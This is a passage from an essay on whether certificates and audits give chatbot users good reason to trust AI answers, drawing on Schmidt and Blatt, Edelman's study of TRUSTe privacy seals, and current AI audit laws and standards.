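Schmidt and Blatt do not deny that a reliable process can give knowledge to someone who has no idea it is reliable. But they think a theory meant to guide action must require more, because the officer has to decide whether to trust the robot and can't look at her own situation from outside. A responsible user needs reasons she can give for thinking the process is reliable.

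A developer can give technical reasons for trusting an AI, but most users can't, and they also have trouble telling good experts from bad ones. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the best reason for most users is a certificate from an institution that applies recognised standards and that expert communities keep under scrutiny. Developers must give this institution what Schmidt and Blatt call a *construction model*, which describes the system's main components, how they work together, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. The certifier's access to this information is part of why users can do without an account of how the system works.

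Suppose a friend asks the chatbot user why she believes the answer about her two drugs, and she replies, "It's certified." Her reply doesn't by itself meet any of the five demands. Whether the certificate tracks competence depends on the testing body, and whether she has a defeater depends on what else she has heard. Someone who trusts a free badge could give the same reply.

Whether she meets the justified-link requirement depends on whether she has grounds for trusting the certifier. If she knows that this testing body has a good public record, she is justified in believing that its certificate indicates competence, so she meets the requirement even if she could never assess the test. She also meets the explicit-inference requirement if she believed the answer because she thought of the certificate, but not if she thought of it only when her friend asked. In either case, she doesn't meet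 the understanding requirement, since she can't explain why the certificate goes to the right systems.

Schmidt and Blatt argue that people in liberal democracies will mostly be justified in trusting certifiers, because free speech allows others to expose misconduct. This is some reason to trust certifiers as a group, but a much weaker reason to trust a particular one, since perhaps nobody has investigated it.

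### Who checks the certifier?

*Accreditation bodies* assess whether certifiers are competent and impartial, so a user might trust the chatbot because of its certificate and trust the certificate because the certifier is accredited. But accreditation is another signal, and an accreditation body can be lax too, so the metareliability problem returns at every step. If a government department supervises the accreditation body, the user needs a reason to trust the department. If accreditation bodies supervise one another, the justification becomes circular.

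It is possible to work out how much each step matters. In the invented markets from the beginning, a strict body certified 41 of 100 systems and a lax one certified 69, with 27 competent systems in each group. Suppose that half of all certifiers are strict and half are lax, and that each examines 100 systems of this kind. An accreditation body approves 90% of the strict certifiers and 30% of the lax ones. The chance that a system with a certificate from an accredited certifier is competent is then

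(0.9 × 27 + 0.3 × 27) / (0.9 × 41 + 0.3 × 69) ≈ 56%.

| What the user knows about the certifier | Chance that a certified system is competent |
|---|---|
| It may be strict or lax | 49% |
| It is accredited, but half of all accreditation bodies approve every certifier | 52% |
| It is accredited by a body of the quality described above | 56% |
| It is strict | 66% |

Good accreditation helps less than one might expect, partly because lax certifiers issue more certificates than strict ones. No number of supervisors above the certifier can raise the figure above 66%, the level for a certificate from a strict certifier. Doubts about the supervisors cannot lower it below 49% unless the supervisors favour lax certifiers. So the series of questions may be endless, but the later ones make only a limited difference to what the user should believe.

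That is reassuring only if she has reason to accept the starting figures. If nine certifiers in ten were lax, a certificate from an unknown certifier would leave her with a chance of about 41%. To find out how informative certificates are, somebody has to compare certified products with uncertified ones, without relying on another certificate.

### The seals that marked worse websites

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, made such a comparison for websites. In the 2000s, many sites displayed privacy seals from private organisations, and the best-known issuer was TRUSTe. Edelman took about half a million of the most popular sites and checked which ones had a seal. To find out which were trustworthy, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form a separate email address and counted the messages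 that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on virtual computers and looked for spyware. (Edelman disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board.)

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was therefore not a sign of trustworthiness, since about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of the others. The TRUSTe sites were still significantly worse when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which suggests that the difference did not arise only because sites with a seal were more complicated and so could fail more tests.

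He explains this by *adverse selection*, which occurs when one side of a market knows something the other doesn't, and the people with the worst hidden qualities want a deal the most. For example, bad drivers want more car insurance than good ones. Similarly, a dishonest website wants a seal because it needs to look honest, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study that its process was rigorous, since an average of 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right about the facts. A certifier can distinguish good applicants from bad ones, and its seal can still be a bad sign if untrustworthy sites are more likely to apply. Suppose that 2,500 of 100,000 sites are untrustworthy, and that 4% of these apply for a seal, compared with 1% of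 the honest ones. That makes 1,075 applicants, 100 of them untrustworthy. If the certifier rejects half of the untrustworthy applicants and 8% of the honest ones, it will reject about 12% overall. Yet about 5.3% of the sites with its seal will be untrustworthy, more than twice the share in the whole market.

SiteAdvisor's tests also covered things that TRUSTe didn't promise to check. TRUSTe certified how a site handled personal data, and its rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. Users seem to have taken the seal as a mark of general good conduct. If they did, some of the fault lay in that inference.

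BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme that required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, did better. It had given its privacy seal to 287 of the sites, and only three of those were untrustworthy. At the rate for other sites, about seven would have been, so the difference could be chance. Its checks were slow, few sites took part, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

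A visitor who believed that every site with the TRUSTe seal was trustworthy would have been right almost 95% of the time, so she could count as justified under process reliabilism. But sites without the seal were slightly more likely to be trustworthy.

The TRUSTe case is awkward for Schmidt and Blatt's general ground for trust. TRUSTe worked in a liberal democracy, and critics had attacked it in the press as early as 2002, yet eBay and Microsoft still displayed its seal years later. Schmidt and Blatt could answer that TRUSTe lacked the recognised standards and constant expert scrutiny they require. But then a user needs a reason to think that a certifier has both before relying on it.

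### Liability, competition and public records

One way to make certifiers careful, without anyone having to certify them, is for courts to make them pay for harm caused by products they certified. Neither seal programme accepted this risk. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine's disclaimed liability. Edelman suggests that certifiers might have to pay when they fall below a reasonable standard of care.

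Liability works only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the certifier. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year. Suppose there were a 1% chance (an invented figure) that anyone would trace the harm done by a bad site. A certifier concerned only with money would then turn down that fee only if it expected to pay more than about $800,000 when the harm was traced. Harm from a chatbot's wrong answer about drugs could be even harder to trace, particularly if only one patient in 1,000 suffers it.

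Competition can lower or raise certification standards. Developers usually choose and pay the certifier, so a certifier that fails too many of them may lose their business. But large buyers can demand stricter standards. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) give the example of SOC 2 in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. This voluntary audit of how companies protect customers' data spread because business customers began to demand it. A hospital might likewise insist on a strict certificate for chatbots, and could check the results against its own patients' records. A single user can't do either. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also admit that many buyers care more about price, speed or brand.

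Public records are most useful when the certifier doesn't write them. TRUSTe published reports on users' complaints, but it decided that none of the 3,416 it received from January 2003 onward required a member to change anything. SiteAdvisor's data were informative because they could show that the seal was worthless. Edelman proposes that regulators publish complaints about certified sites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines.

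Even good evidence may take a long time to affect what people trust. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal kept its value because some users judged it by the respectable companies that had carried it first. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, while 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (He judged the earlier members by how their sites behaved later, so the early figures are estimates.)

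These checks can therefore end the series of certifiers in practice, but only where errors come to light and somebody is penalized for them. Externalists would say the user need not know any of this. If the fear of lawsuits keeps a testing body strict, its certificate tracks competence whether or not she has heard of the lawsuits. Under the justified-link requirement, she needs some reason to believe the certificate is good. A newspaper report that certified chatbots made fewer errors would be enough, even if she did not know what kept the testers honest. She might need to know that only under the understanding requirement.

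### What current schemes attest

A user in October 2026 also has to ask whether a certificate covers accurate answers, safe operation or a sound management process. None of the laws and standards below certifies that a chatbot's answers are accurate.

| Scheme | Status | What it attests | What a user may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly a sound process, but accuracy is one of the duties | Nothing yet; later, that the provider had to meet these duties |
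| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | A sound management process | The developer has procedures for managing AI |
| California's AB 1405 | Registration of auditors from January 2029 | Audits of internal controls, by auditors who must be independent | The auditor is registered and can be struck off |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | A process for preventing catastrophes | An auditor has checked whether the developer follows the law |
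| Proposal of July 2026 | Not in force | Real-world outcomes | Depends on the outcomes measured |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI cover risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and a formal assessment of whether the system conforms, according to a summary by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. They were due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, users can't assume that a product on sale in Europe has met these duties. A general chatbot may not count as high-risk even if people ask it about drugs.

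ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rate it as strong on checking processes but give it the lowest mark for attention to real-world effects. They note that a system could meet all its requirements without measurably benefiting its users. These are their own ratings, based on published documents. If they are right, certification under the standard is direct evidence about the developer's procedures but at most indirect evidence about the chatbot's answers.

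*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), a California law, will require anyone who audits a company's internal controls for compliance with state law on AI to register with a state agency. Auditors may not check their own work, and individuals may not audit the parts of a company they worked on in the past year. Auditors must also describe the basis for any claims they make about how accurate their methods are. But the law doesn't require the agency to test auditors before registering them, and the agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement. The agency will collect reports of misconduct, which it need not publish, and can remove an auditor. So registration gives a user some reason to think an auditor is accountable, but little reason to think it is competent.

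Illinois will require annual audits of developers that make the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide to the act by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that auditors must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied. The act addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a developer could pass every audit even if its chatbot harmed patients one at a time by giving wrong answers about drugs.

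Because the audit is compulsory, it can't attract only the worst developers, which removes the kind of adverse selection that Edelman found. Developers still choose their auditors, however. They can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other, but an auditor who finds many faults could still lose next year's contract. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so outsiders will be able to check some of the work. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer the act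 covers.

The proposal by Papakonstantinou and colleagues comes closest to what the chatbot user needs. They want independent bodies to certify what happens when people use a system, and to keep checking after its release. They also want certifiers' decisions compared regularly for consistency, which could reveal a lax certifier but not a mistake that all certifiers share. In June 2026 Connecticut approved a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess AI systems against the state's safety and governance objectives, not patients' results.

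The proposed certificates would have several levels, partly modelled on a rating scheme for green buildings that doesn't require a perfect score on any one criterion. A system strong on safety and transparency could earn the lowest level before anyone has long-term evidence of its results. So a user who saw only the seal still couldn't infer that the chatbot's answers about drugs were usually right. To support that inference, the certifier would have to state on the certificate which questions it tested and how often ordinary users ended up with a false belief.

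A certificate for good management might still be a useful sign of accuracy if well-run developers build more accurate chatbots. Researchers could test this by comparing the error rates of chatbots from certified and uncertified developers, much as Edelman compared websites. Until someone does, a user who infers accurate answers from good management is making the same kind of unsupported inference as people who took a privacy seal to mean that a website was honest.
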